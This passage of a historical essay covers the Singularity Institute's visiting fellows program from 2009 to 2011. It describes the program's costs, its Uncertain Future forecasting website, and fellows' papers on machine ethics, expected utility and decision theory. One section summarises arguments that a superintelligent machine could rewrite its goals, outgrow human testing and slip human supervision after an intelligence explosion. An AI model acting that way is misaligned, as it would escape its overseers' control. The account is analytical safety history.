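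xuenay described fellows as "basically being free to do whatever they want". He and some of the others had found this difficult at first, though he had come to prefer it. It wasn't quite what applicants had heard in December, when a doctoral student asked whether he could bring an AI project of his own, since the house would be more fun than his father's basement. Staff told him that fellows had less freedom than that. They should do whatever most reduced existential risk, and this was unlikely to be an AI project that someone was already attached to. Perhaps the rule was mainly for keeping unsuitable projects out, and people could choose freely among the suitable ones after they arrived.

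In the spring of 2010 the house introduced a points system to help with these choices. According to Blume, who hadn't used it himself, fellows still picked their own projects, but the points gave them a rough idea of which ones were most valuable. Whoever set the points faced the same difficulty, since nobody knew how much a wiki article or a conference paper reduced the risk of extinction.

One volunteer came for a month that summer and did whatever work was needed at the time. He thought of the Institute as a start-up that happened to be a think tank. He taught someone to program in C, worked on a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread other people's writing and helped prepare the Singularity Summit, held in San Francisco in August. He also drafted a paper of his own. He liked his month there.

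Another visitor compared his two-week stay to one long LessWrong meetup. The stay included rationality exercises and a lot of conversation, and he changed his mind about some questions concerning AI. The most visible results were a LessWrong post and a wiki entry, which he found easier to write among people who considered this a good use of time. He valued being "in the network" afterwards. He still planned to reduce existential risk by succeeding in a field he enjoyed and giving away some of the money.

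Neither man had a set task or a supervisor who decided what he should produce. The man who volunteered for a month was a capable programmer who looked for tasks and found them. Someone less confident could probably have spent the same month talking, and would have been less likely to write about it.

Yudkowsky was largely absent. The two-week visitor said Yudkowsky had nothing to do with the program and probably didn't know the visitor was there. Sotala did see him, because Yudkowsky came to the house one Monday for help with his book on rationality. He had written the original essays quickly, with readers commenting on each one, and without that feedback the book was going very slowly. He wanted to find out whether he would write more with people watching. He then invited Sotala to his own place that Wednesday and beat his record for words written in a day. Sotala agreed to go back several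 more times, though he wasn't sure why Yudkowsky had chosen him. It was an unusual use of a visiting fellow's time, but the book was one of the Institute's main projects, and Sotala may have contributed more to it by sitting in the room than by editing the wiki.

Blume told xuenay that he agreed with Michael Vassar's comparison of the house to a university. He thought the program existed to make people more capable and rational, and to teach them how hard the problem of existential risk was. Yudkowsky hoped to hand that problem to a machine smarter than people. The alternative was to hand it to a large community of able people who would think of new solutions, and Blume believed the fellows program should start that community. He said the program did this fairly well but needed better ways to pass on knowledge and make people disciplined, organised and productive.

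Universities also employ people whose work includes disagreeing with one another. When Sotala asked about humanity's prospects, Blume said that people smarter than him seemed to put the chance of extinction at about 60%, and he deferred to them. He was open about this, and deferring to better-informed people is often reasonable. But if many fellows formed their estimates this way, a house full of people who gave the 60% estimate contained only a few independent opinions.

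### Berkeley and Jasen Murray

The program left Santa Clara in the second half of 2010, or possibly in the first days of 2011. The evidence is a LessWrong post, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, by someone who wanted to visit while in San Francisco from 9 to 11 January 2011. The writer knew of a house in Santa Clara and had read that it had moved, or was moving, to Berkeley, but couldn't find an address. A reply explained that the program had temporary arrangements while it moved to a more permanent location, and that visitors should contact Jasen.

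The Institute may not have found the permanent location before the program ended. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky they were thinking about upgrading their living and working facilities.

Jasen was Jasen Murray, who had taken over from Salamon. The Institute doesn't seem to have announced the change, but somebody replaced Salamon's address with Murray's in the LessWrong version of the December 2009 call. The copy that McCabe forwarded directs applications to Salamon. She was still receiving them in May 2010, so Murray probably took over applications between that summer and the turn of the year, at about the time of the move. He may have been managing the house before then.

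By February, Murray was running the program and living on the premises. The staff told Karnofsky that the program had served "a lot of different purposes" but was mostly a way to bring interesting people to spend a few months with them. That same month, fellows were trying to work out a formal model of friendliness.

### What it cost

The staff estimated that the program cost about $15,000 a month. At that rate, a full year would cost $180,000, which is 36% of the $500,000 they estimated the Institute spent annually and slightly more than Yudkowsky, Vassar and Salamon earned combined. These are all round numbers from an interview, and the yearly figure assumes that the program cost as much in other months as it did in February 2011.

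Karnofsky's notes contain two incompatible statements about who received money. According to the first, all the fellows and Murray got room and board plus $1,500 a month. According to the second, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk got the $1,500, and everyone else got just room and board.

The second version is more likely because it agrees with the terms of December 2009, when ordinary fellows received no stipend and the Institute could arrange one for people it asked to stay. The contradiction may have arisen when Murray and Amy Willey corrected the notes after the interview. Some of their corrections went straight into the text, so one of them may have added the accurate sentence without anyone deleting the wrong one.

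The two versions imply programs of different sizes. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 a month for each person's living costs, a program that also paid everyone $1,500 could have supported six people, including Murray, on $15,000. If only three people were paid, the $10,500 left after their payments would have covered living costs for about ten people, including those three. Blume also mentioned cooking for ten people in the spring of 2010. These estimates are rough because rents in Berkeley may have been different.

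### Whether it paid for itself

The staff also told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", but they gave no figures.

Blume and the Swedish programmer from the 2009 summer planned to donate part of their pay, and the programmer had apparently found a job in the Bay Area by December. The Institute encouraged such plans. In the December thread, its staff described an informal career network for people who wanted to earn and donate, and said that Peter Platzer, a donor, was offering them job coaching. One reader wondered whether people would start applying just to get into the Silicon Valley job market. Another joked that offering job help in return for a tenth of one's income made the Institute look even more like a cult, and added that this was fine.

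The sums are harder to believe. The Institute had taken in $250,000 to $450,000 over the previous year, excluding Peter Thiel's gift. To cover $180,000, the program would have had to raise the equivalent of 40% to 72% of that. Blume was still looking for the job in the spring of 2010. If he carried out his plan to support two or three interns, he would give $24,000 to $36,000 a year, so the Institute needed five to eight donors like him.

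The claim is more plausible if the program cost less earlier on. Ten people at $1,000 a month would have cost $120,000 a year, and "almost" allows for a shortfall. One large gift from someone impressed by the house could also have made up most of the total. The two biggest supporters the staff named were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but the staff didn't connect either man with the fellows.

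The program could also attract donors who never took part in it. Brandon Reinhart wrote in *SIAI* (2011), his review of the Institute's finances, that he began looking into the organisation after reading about the visiting fellows and, later, the Rationality Boot Camp. He had not donated before then. If the staff were counting people like him, the claim is more plausible but almost impossible to check, because donors usually have several reasons for giving.

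Even an exact total of the donations would have to be compared with what the same people would have given anyway. Most fellows came from LessWrong and already cared about existential risk, and some would have donated without taking part in the program. The staff's statement is best taken as an impression that former fellows and their friends were giving generously. That may well have been true, but it doesn't establish that the program cost the Institute almost nothing.

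### The end in March 2011

Murray added a comment to Karnofsky's notes saying that the "current incarnation" of the program would finish at the end of March. The Rationality Boot Camp would follow in June. He gave no reason. Housing may have played a part, since the program had been in temporary quarters at the start of the year. The Institute may also have wanted a more scheduled program, since the new one had fixed dates and a declared subject. A year earlier, Blume had been asking for better training in discipline and effectiveness.

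## The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website built by interns and fellows

The summer interns and visiting fellows' most concrete joint project was a website called The Uncertain Future. Visitors answered questions about computers, brains and wars, and the site used their answers to calculate the probability of human-level AI by each year up to 2070.

The Institute began the project in 2008. Several of the expert opinions quoted beside the questions have a retrieval date of 9 August 2008, during the first intern summer. In July 2009, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced the site as an interactive web application at a conference on computing and philosophy near Barcelona.

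The surviving version of the paper lists five authors: Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Michael Anissimov under the Institute's name, and Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson as visiting fellows. It is a reissue under the Institute's later name, so these affiliations may not match their positions in 2009. McCabe was the Yale reader who later passed on Salamon's call, and Nelson was Mike Blume's partner in the start-up Honest AI.

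Other people worked on the site but did not co-author the paper. The Swedish developer wrote under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that he had spent part of his five weeks "continuing" the project. The site's FAQ is in English, but its code is marked as Swedish, probably because he worked on it.

The site's launch date is unclear. Timelines Wiki lists a launch in October 2009 and a beta version in December, although a beta usually comes before a launch. The site probably went online unfinished and improved afterward. Salamon's call at the start of December listed "editing and publicizing" it among the current projects, so the Institute evidently thought the text needed work and too few people knew about the site.

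### What a visitor did

There were nine questions, the last in several parts. For most of them the visitor adjusted a curve on the screen, placing its centre at their best guess and making it as wide as they were unsure. In order, the questions covered:

1. The probability that human-level AI is possible in principle on non-biological hardware.
2. The year when Moore's law stops. This is the pattern by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
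3. The computing power needed to simulate a human brain.
4. The money available to the best-funded project.
5. The year when people understand the brain well enough to copy it in software.
6. The year when someone builds human-level AI by a different route.
7. The yearly risk of a major nuclear war, near 2010 and near 2070.
8. The risk of other disasters that would set back science.
9. The speed-up in research from making people more intelligent.

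The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined a "human-level" AI as one that would solve problems and pursue goals about as well as a person, though it needn't be conscious or have a sense of humour. The builders called the AI in questions 3 to 5 neuromorphic, meaning that programmers would copy the brain in enough detail to reproduce its intelligence without having to understand how it all worked.

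Few visitors could have had informed views on all nine subjects, so the builders put quotations from experts beside the questions, with buttons that loaded the builders' interpretation of each expert's opinion. The experts disagreed widely, for example on the computing power of a brain. The button for the philosopher Nick Bostrom loaded a curve centred on about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, while the curve for the inventor Ray Kurzweil was centred on about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, some 60,000 times less. Bostrom's curve was also much wider, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of ten for Kurzweil's.

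### How the answers became a forecast

To illustrate the basic arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 0.7 chance that hardware will be good enough by 2030. If it is, they think there's a 0.5 chance that the software follows in time, and then a 0.9 chance that nothing disrupts research first. The chance of AI by 2030 is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315, which is less than one in three even though each step has at least a 0.5 chance.

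The site's first calculation also multiplied three numbers, but they differed slightly from these. *A5 Math*, the builders' long explanation of the calculation, gives the probability of brain-like AI in a given year as the probability that AI is possible in principle, times the probability of enough hardware by that year, times the probability of enough knowledge of the brain. The first number was the same for every year, so someone who gave AI a 60% chance of being possible would never see the curve for brain-like AI rise above 60%.

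A later calculation accounted for disruption because its timing matters. A nuclear war in 2040 can't prevent an AI built in 2030, so a fixed number like the 0.9 above would not work for every year on the graph.

The hardware calculation shows why whole distributions are more informative than single numbers. It compared the computing power a dollar buys with a threshold, the computing power needed divided by the money available. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a brain needs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and the largest project has a billion dollars. The threshold is a billion operations per second per dollar. If a dollar buys ten billion in 2030, the project could buy ten times the computing power it needs, and someone using only best guesses would conclude that hardware is no obstacle.

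Suppose the same person thinks their figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and their figures for money and for computing power per dollar by a factor of about three. Most of the site's curves were lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, which suits guesses that could be wrong by several powers of ten. Measured in powers of ten, the three standard deviations are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and they combine as √(2² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 2.1. The best guess is one power of ten above the threshold, less than half the combined standard deviation, so the probability of enough hardware is about 0.68.

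In 2020, ten years earlier, five fewer doublings would leave the project with only about a third of the hardware it needed. Best guesses alone would therefore rule out AI in that year, but the full distributions still give a probability of about 0.41, because the brain may need far less computing power than this person supposes. Under the distributions, the probability rises slowly, starting long before the date when the best guesses change the answer from no to yes and continuing long after it.

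The site did this for every year from 2010 to 2070, with some refinements. For instance, it had computing power per dollar level off gradually, rather than ending Moore's law abruptly in the year the visitor chose. The curve for brain knowledge used a logarithmic scale of years since 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began.

The next step included AI built by other routes. *A6 Math* added the two probabilities and subtracted their product, so that cases where both kinds of AI exist were not counted twice. If brain-like AI had a 0.3 chance by some year and the other kind 0.4, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58.

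Disasters and human enhancement came last. *A8 Math* gives a single probability that nuclear war or any other kind of disaster has happened by a given year. Small yearly risks add up over a period this long. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the experts the builders quoted, put the risk of nuclear war between major powers at 1% a year. If that rate held for 60 years, the chance of at least one such war would be about 45%.

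The main form of enhancement was iterated embryo selection, a proposed way to breed many generations in a laboratory. Scientists would turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, keep the embryos with the most wanted genes, and repeat, without waiting for anyone to grow up. In the FAQ, the builders explained it at far greater length than human-level AI. In the model, enhanced scientists sped up research "as though time were running faster". *A9 Math* starts with 100,000 researchers, so if the enhanced scientists did as much work as another 100,000, each calendar year would count as two years of research.

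The last graph gave the probability that either human-level AI or a catastrophe had interrupted normal life by each year. The graph before it covered AI alone.

### The argument against single stories

Rayhawk and her co-authors argued in their paper that the usual ways of thinking about the future were particularly bad for AI. Extending a historical trend requires assuming that conditions will stay similar, which may well be false over 60 years. Writing detailed scenarios involves so many uncertain factors that it would take a great number of them to cover the plausible outcomes. They complained that the best-known futurists concentrated on a single scenario.

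They also drew on research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the conjunction fallacy. People often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make a story less probable. If a story depends on five independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the whole story has a 17% chance, but a reader may find it convincing because every step is probable. According to the paper, many users discovered that they had given less than half of their total probability to the course of events they had thought of as the main one.

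This matters most to planners. A government that prepares for the most vivid scenario is likely to neglect the many duller ones. The authors pointed out that published futurists were confidently making incompatible predictions, so at least some had to be overconfident.

They also argued that the site could help people find the source of a disagreement. Two people who expect AI in 2030 and 2100 may find, by answering the nine questions, that they agree about hardware and differ only about neuroscience, which gives them something specific to investigate. This seems the best reason for building the site, since it holds even if nobody's final curve is accurate.

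The argument against single stories is sound, but the paper shows only that a better method was possible. It gives no forecast for AI and no data on what users entered or whether the exercise changed their minds. It also gives no number to support its claim about many users.

### The weak points

The site could only work out the consequences of the answers visitors entered. Its builders compared it to "the Socratic method", and it was quite good for checking whether someone's beliefs were consistent. Its graphs were evidence about when AI would arrive only if the visitor already knew something about the subject. Because they showed smooth curves calculated to the year, people could easily mistake a guess for a finding.

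In the FAQ, the builders answered the objection that probabilities make no sense for technologies nobody has built. They wrote that a pedestrian looks out for cars and not for falling anvils, despite having no statistics on anvils. The example shows that people can rank dangers without data, but not that they can tell a 30% chance from a 50% one, a difference that would noticeably change the graph.

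They also warned visitors that people tend to be overconfident and to shift their guesses towards a number they have just seen. They advised making the curves wider and not using the site's defaults as a starting point. The expert buttons worked against this advice. Expert opinion wasn't a very firm basis either. *How We're Predicting AI*, a later study, found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

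Some of the buttons were also questionable interpretations of the experts' views. The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program isn't enough for thinking, and the builders turned this into a 5% chance that human-level AI is possible. But they defined human-level AI by its performance, so it didn't need to think in Searle's sense. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist, suspected that nobody could encode the brain's software in a computer at all. His button still predicted that people would have the necessary knowledge around 2266, because a lognormal curve assumes that the event will eventually happen.

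The model's most serious problem, which its builders acknowledged, was that it treated a visitor's answers as independent. In the invented example, 0.5 was the chance of software *if* the hardware existed, so it was safe to multiply. But visitors gave separate curves for hardware and brain knowledge. If these gave 0.7 and 0.5 for some year, multiplying them would give 0.35, but the chance of having both could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on how the two are related.

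The quantities that visitors estimate are very likely to be related, but the model treated them as independent. If a working copy of the brain has to include every neuron, it will need both more computing power and better brain scans than if a rough copy will do. The Uncertain Future's FAQ gives this example and adds that all technologies might develop faster or slower than a visitor expects. The model therefore gave too little probability to AI arriving very early and to long stagnation, which worked against the project's aim of making people take unlikely futures seriously.

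Visitors could change the numbers but not the model's structure. The money available to the largest project, for instance, was uncertain but stayed the same from 2010 to 2070, although a project that seemed close to success would probably attract a lot more. The speed-up calculation treated a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years, but much research can't begin until earlier research is finished.

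The builders divided brain-like AI into several questions but asked visitors simply to guess a date for every other kind, even though they wanted people to move beyond such overall impressions. Going by *A6 Math*, they also don't seem to have multiplied that second curve by the visitor's answer about whether AI was possible in principle, so a visitor who thought AI almost certainly impossible could still get a high probability of it by answering question 6 carelessly.

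### What became of the site

The authors regarded the site as an early trial and hoped to build a larger platform where people could add their own variables and data to a shared model. They chose continuous-time Bayes nets, which would allow this and which represent the future as variables that influence one another and can change at any moment. According to Timelines Wiki, the Institute made the code public in February 2011, a month before the visiting fellows program ended, so in principle anyone could have extended it.

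It is unclear how many people used the site, which had some practical drawbacks. Visitors had to install Java, and the original home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, warned that some features didn't work in Internet Explorer, then the most common browser. Answering the questionnaire seriously also took a lot of reading.

The website outlasted the programs. The reissued paper cites it as of August 2012, and a later version of the home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, used the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the Institute adopted in January 2013. The new introduction advertised a model of the next hundred years rather than sixty. The page kept the four-part outline of the questionnaire and the request to install Java 6, so the larger platform had apparently not replaced the trial version. The main browsers later dropped support for Java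 programs in web pages, but a copy of the code survives on a third party's server, with its explanations and expert quotations.

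## Papers and decision theory from the fellows

Besides the paper on The Uncertain Future, people connected with the houses wrote at least three short conference papers and two pieces of mathematics. How much credit the programs deserve depends on each author's position at the time, and the positions printed on the papers aren't reliable. The surviving copies of the conference papers are reissues under the Institute's later name, MIRI. One lists all its authors as "MIRI Visiting Fellows", though the paper predates that name by over three years.

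### Two papers for Tokyo

The proceedings of an October 2009 conference on computing and philosophy at the University of Tokyo include two three-page papers by Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton. Salamon didn't open the rolling program until December, so only the summer program could have contributed to them.

The visiting fellows program probably contributed to the papers by Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton. A Swedish developer who spent five weeks in Santa Clara wrote in a comment on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that he had worked on papers with Shulman and Tarleton. He was very likely Jonsson. He was using his holiday from work, which he would probably have spent on something else without the program. Shulman had been volunteering for years and might well have written the papers anyway. Tarleton's position that summer is unclear.

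Researchers in machine ethics try to make robots and other artificial agents behave well. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, argued that the field relied on four assumptions that would fail for a machine far more intelligent than people:

- People design the machine, and it can't change its own structure. If it can, it needs goals that it has no wish to rewrite.
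- People are more powerful than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate. A more powerful machine would have to want what people want for its own sake.
- People can test the machine in conditions like those it will work in. As its abilities grow, its conditions change, and motives that were harmless in the laboratory may become catastrophic.
- People build the machine in small steps and supervise each one. An intelligence explosion could skip many steps and leave the machine free to act on whatever goals it had at the time.

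They borrowed Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines, which follow rules about what to do when certain things happen, and choice machines, which have explicit values and pick whichever action best serves those values. A nursing robot built as a situation-action machine might call a doctor whenever a patient's pulse drops but do nothing about a fire. A choice machine that valued the patient's health would deal with both. They concluded that a superintelligence would have to be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflected humanity's.

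The argument is clear, but little of it was new. For three of the four problems, the authors cited a book chapter that Yudkowsky had published in 2008. They were bringing the Institute's ideas to academics who hadn't come across them, as Salamon had asked her volunteers to do. Their solution also has an obvious danger, because a choice machine with slightly wrong values will pursue them everywhere, whereas a rigid machine with a bad rule fails only in the situations the rule covers.

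Their other paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), explains why the values would be hard to get right. Some researchers had proposed basing machines' values on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Shulman and his co-authors replied that consequentialism has many "free variables", on which people's intuitions conflict. For example, suppose a policy would double the population and make everyone slightly less happy. A programmer would have to choose between a theory that adds up happiness, which favours the policy, and one that averages it, which doesn't.

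They also compared a machine built on an ethical theory with a person who professes the same theory. When the theory recommends something appalling, the person usually has ordinary scruples to fall back on, but the machine might have none. They recommended that machine ethics draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements. That would help describe human values, though it wouldn't settle which of two conflicting intuitions a machine should follow.

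### Whether intelligence is simple

A year later, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) addressed a question about forecasting in the proceedings of the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. János Kramár, who was at Harvard, is the only author listed as a visiting fellow, and the reissue lists the other two as affiliated with the Institute itself.

"How Intelligible is Intelligence?" examined whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or whether intelligence is a collection of specialized methods. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had joked that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the breakthrough. Some evolutionary psychologists thought the mind was more like a Swiss army knife, with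 many specialized tools.

If McCarthy was right, human-level AI would probably come from a conceptual breakthrough, without much warning, and might then improve very quickly. But people might also understand it well enough to prove that it was safe. If intelligence is instead made up of many separate tricks, progress should be gradual, and the resulting AI should be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. The Institute's plan for Friendly AI therefore depended on intelligence being fairly simple, which would also make a sudden and dangerous takeoff more likely.

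The authors thought the evidence leaned that way. With unlimited computing power, some learning programs that fit in 100 lines of code would eventually predict any computable source of data as well as any other computable method. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same material. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates.

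They also gave evidence for the other side. The short programs need unlimited computing power, which doesn't exist, and may have no practical equivalent. Nervous systems might have required a coincidence so unlikely that most planets with life never produce them. People would still find themselves on a planet where it had happened, because the others would have no observers. The history of AI included both general methods and special tricks, such as Google's PageRank. They called their case "extremely preliminary".

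Its main weakness is that it assumes a design that is easy to enlarge is also easy to understand. The primate brain grew larger through evolution without anyone understanding its design. A short, general learning procedure can likewise produce a finished program that nobody can read, as happened with later neural networks. In that case AI could arrive quickly and still be too opaque for anyone to prove it safe.

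### De Blanc's theorem

The most technical result, by the mathematician Peter de Blanc, concerns expected utility. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and expected utility is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that for a certain kind of ideal agent, this sum is undefined if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be.

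For example, suppose an agent considers an endless list of possible worlds, where world number *n* has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If world *n* has a utility of 3<sup>n</sup>, it contributes (3/2)<sup>n</sup> to the expected utility. The contributions start at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 and reach about 57.7 by the tenth world. Less likely worlds contribute more, so the total grows without limit.

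If good and bad worlds alternate, with utilities of −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the running total of expected utility goes −1.5, 0.75, −2.63, 2.44. The swings keep getting wider, so the expected utility is undefined rather than infinite.

Some unlimited utilities are harmless. If world *n* were worth only 1.5<sup>n</sup>, the contributions would be 0.75<sup>n</sup>, and they would add up to 3. De Blanc had to prove that his agent could never be so lucky. He made four main assumptions:

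1. The agent gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could generate.
2. There is a computable floor under these probabilities. For example, the environment generated by program number *i* might have a probability of at least some fixed fraction of 1/2<sup>i</sup>.
3. Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
4. Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find finite strings of perceptions that guarantee as much of it as anyone cares to name.

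The first two describe agents such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent machine. De Blanc thought the third was perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves.

The proof uses a fast-growing sequence of numbers. The *n*th number is the largest output from the first *n* programs on a list, counting only those that stop when run with the input zero. The sequence exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of *n*.

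De Blanc then turned each record-setting program into an environment that runs the program, searches for perceptions worth at least the program's output, and shows them to the agent. Since a program can carry out this conversion, the lower bounds on the environments' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate. Infinitely many of the environments have utilities large enough to outweigh this shrinkage, making probability times utility at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge to a finite total.

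The agent can't avoid the problem by acting differently, because its actions don't affect these environments. Learning doesn't help either, because de Blanc built the environments to be consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, so experience never rules them out.

If utility is unlimited only in the good direction, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If it is unlimited in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined. In either case the agent can't rank its options. The problem is closely related to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward, which he can always increase to offset the victim's disbelief.

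De Blanc listed several ways to avoid the problem. An agent could consider fewer environments, but then it could never discover that it was living in one it had left out. It could have a utility function that no program can compute, and he gave an example that has no upper limit but still produces finite expected utilities. It could care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply, though a similar one might. The simplest remedy was to cap utility, which always works mathematically, but an agent near the cap would value saving a thousand worlds hardly any more than saving one.

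A ceiling on utility also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers agents like AIXI with many kinds of utility function, and also requires the function to be continuous. Without that requirement, a button could be worth 1 − 1/*t* to an agent that first presses it at step *t*, and nothing to an agent that never does. Pressing it at step 2 is worth 0.5, and at step 10 it's worth 0.9. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best, even though utility never reaches 1.

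The houses contributed little to the theorem, since de Blanc had proved an earlier version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), before the first summer program. In 2009 he gave his affiliation as the mathematics department of Temple University and described the paper as "written in association with" the Institute, which could mean anything from a stay in Santa Clara to some emails.

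### An agent that changes its picture of the world

De Blanc's position had changed by February 2011, when Karnofsky's notes listed him as a research fellow. That title normally went to staff, but de Blanc received the same support from the fellows program as Steve Rayhawk. The two had been surveying the literature on general AI and were then preparing demonstrations for a conference at Google.

That spring de Blanc returned to the assumption that had bothered him in 2009. A designer who wants an AI to care about the world, and not just its own perceptions, has to state the goal in terms of the things the AI believes the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he asked what happens when those beliefs change. His example was an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement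 of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to an atom, in which case its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

He proposed translating the goal automatically. Each model of the world has a finite number of hidden states, a table of how each action moves the agent between them, and a table of what the agent sees in each one. A program looks for two mappings, one from the new model to the old and one back, that make each model, after translation, predict the other as accurately as possible. The agent then values each state in the new model according to the old states it maps to.

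De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The best of ten runs of the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the old middle squares. The agent would therefore go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

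The test wasn't very demanding. The agent can see when it has reached the right-hand end, so almost any translation that preserved its observations would have given the same answer. De Blanc also observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is an overstatement for the new middle square, which is translated back to itself only 28% of the time.

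De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he mainly wanted to interest other people in the problem. The problem was still on Muehlhauser's list of unsolved problems in late 2011. But the paper is the best example of research that the shared house helped along. De Blanc thanked Rayhawk for "extensive criticism" of earlier versions, and they had been working alongside each other while the program provided their room and board.

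### Updateless decision theory

The fellows' other theoretical work started from Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless decision theory soon, so Dai combined ideas from the site's discussions with some of his own. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

It's easiest to understand through a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. In the version on LessWrong, a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

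An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay, because the coin has already landed and paying costs $100 with no chance of winning the $10,000. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, both standard theories recommend refusing. These are causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken.

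Before the toss, both theories favour agreeing to pay. An agent that will pay has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, so paying is worth $4,950 on average, while refusing is worth nothing. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to change itself in advance into one that pays. An AI that can edit its own code could do this, and the Institute didn't want an AI to have reasons to rewrite the part of itself that makes decisions.

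Dai's solution was to treat the agent as a piece of code that the rest of the world runs. The code takes all the agent's memories and observations as input and returns an action. In the puzzle, the world runs the code once when Omega asks for the money and again, in effect, when Omega predicts the answer. The code's output for "tails" therefore determines the result for both heads and tails. The agent considers both results, with the weights it gave them at the start, and pays. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent never discards the possibility of heads.

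The agent still uses evidence in ordinary situations. Dai also imagined an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and the agent predicts each colour. If the first ball is red, the agent does best over all possible orders by giving the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, as an ordinary reasoner would.

Nesov himself had raised the main objection, that the agent hears about the game only after the toss and so never had a chance to commit to paying. He asked whether giving up $100 for a benefit in a world that doesn't exist could count as winning. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* questions the 0.5 in the calculation, because by the time Omega asks, the agent knows the chance of heads is zero.

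The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by its consequences or by the policy it belongs to. It is quite reasonable for a person who meets Omega once to refuse. Someone designing an AI is in a different position, because none of the coins the AI will face have landed yet. The argument for the theory is strongest in this situation, which was the one the Institute cared about. One commenter under Dai's post suggested that the AI should simply do what its creator would have wanted it to do.

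Dai acknowledged two large gaps. The agent needs to estimate the logical consequences of its own output, and he left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody knew how to write. Someone also has to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, which is most of the problem of Friendly AI.

The first version had a further flaw, which Dai addressed in February 2010. It chose the best output for each input separately. Suppose two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers. The best answer to 1 depends on the answer to 2, and copies that reason separately may both say the same thing. The revised theory chooses a complete plan for all inputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it as

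EU(f) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(f, E) U(E).

Here *f* is a plan that assigns an output to every input, *E* is a possible history of the world, *U* is its utility, and *M* is the probability of that history if the agent follows the plan. The agent finds the plan with the highest expected utility, then gives the output that plan assigns to the input it received.

In a comment added to Karnofsky's notes, Jasen Murray said the fellows were "formalizing and Revising" updateless decision theory and researching intelligence augmentation. He didn't say who was involved or how far they had got. Such a project might have produced a paper like McAllister's, but it's unclear whether McAllister had any connection with the house. The decision theory work doesn't seem to have led to a paper by the fellows.

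### Friendliness and the Fermi paradox

Even less is known about the fellows' other work that winter. The staff told Karnofsky that the fellows were "modeling friendliness" but gave no details. The phrase presumably meant trying to define mathematically what would make an AI's goals good for people.

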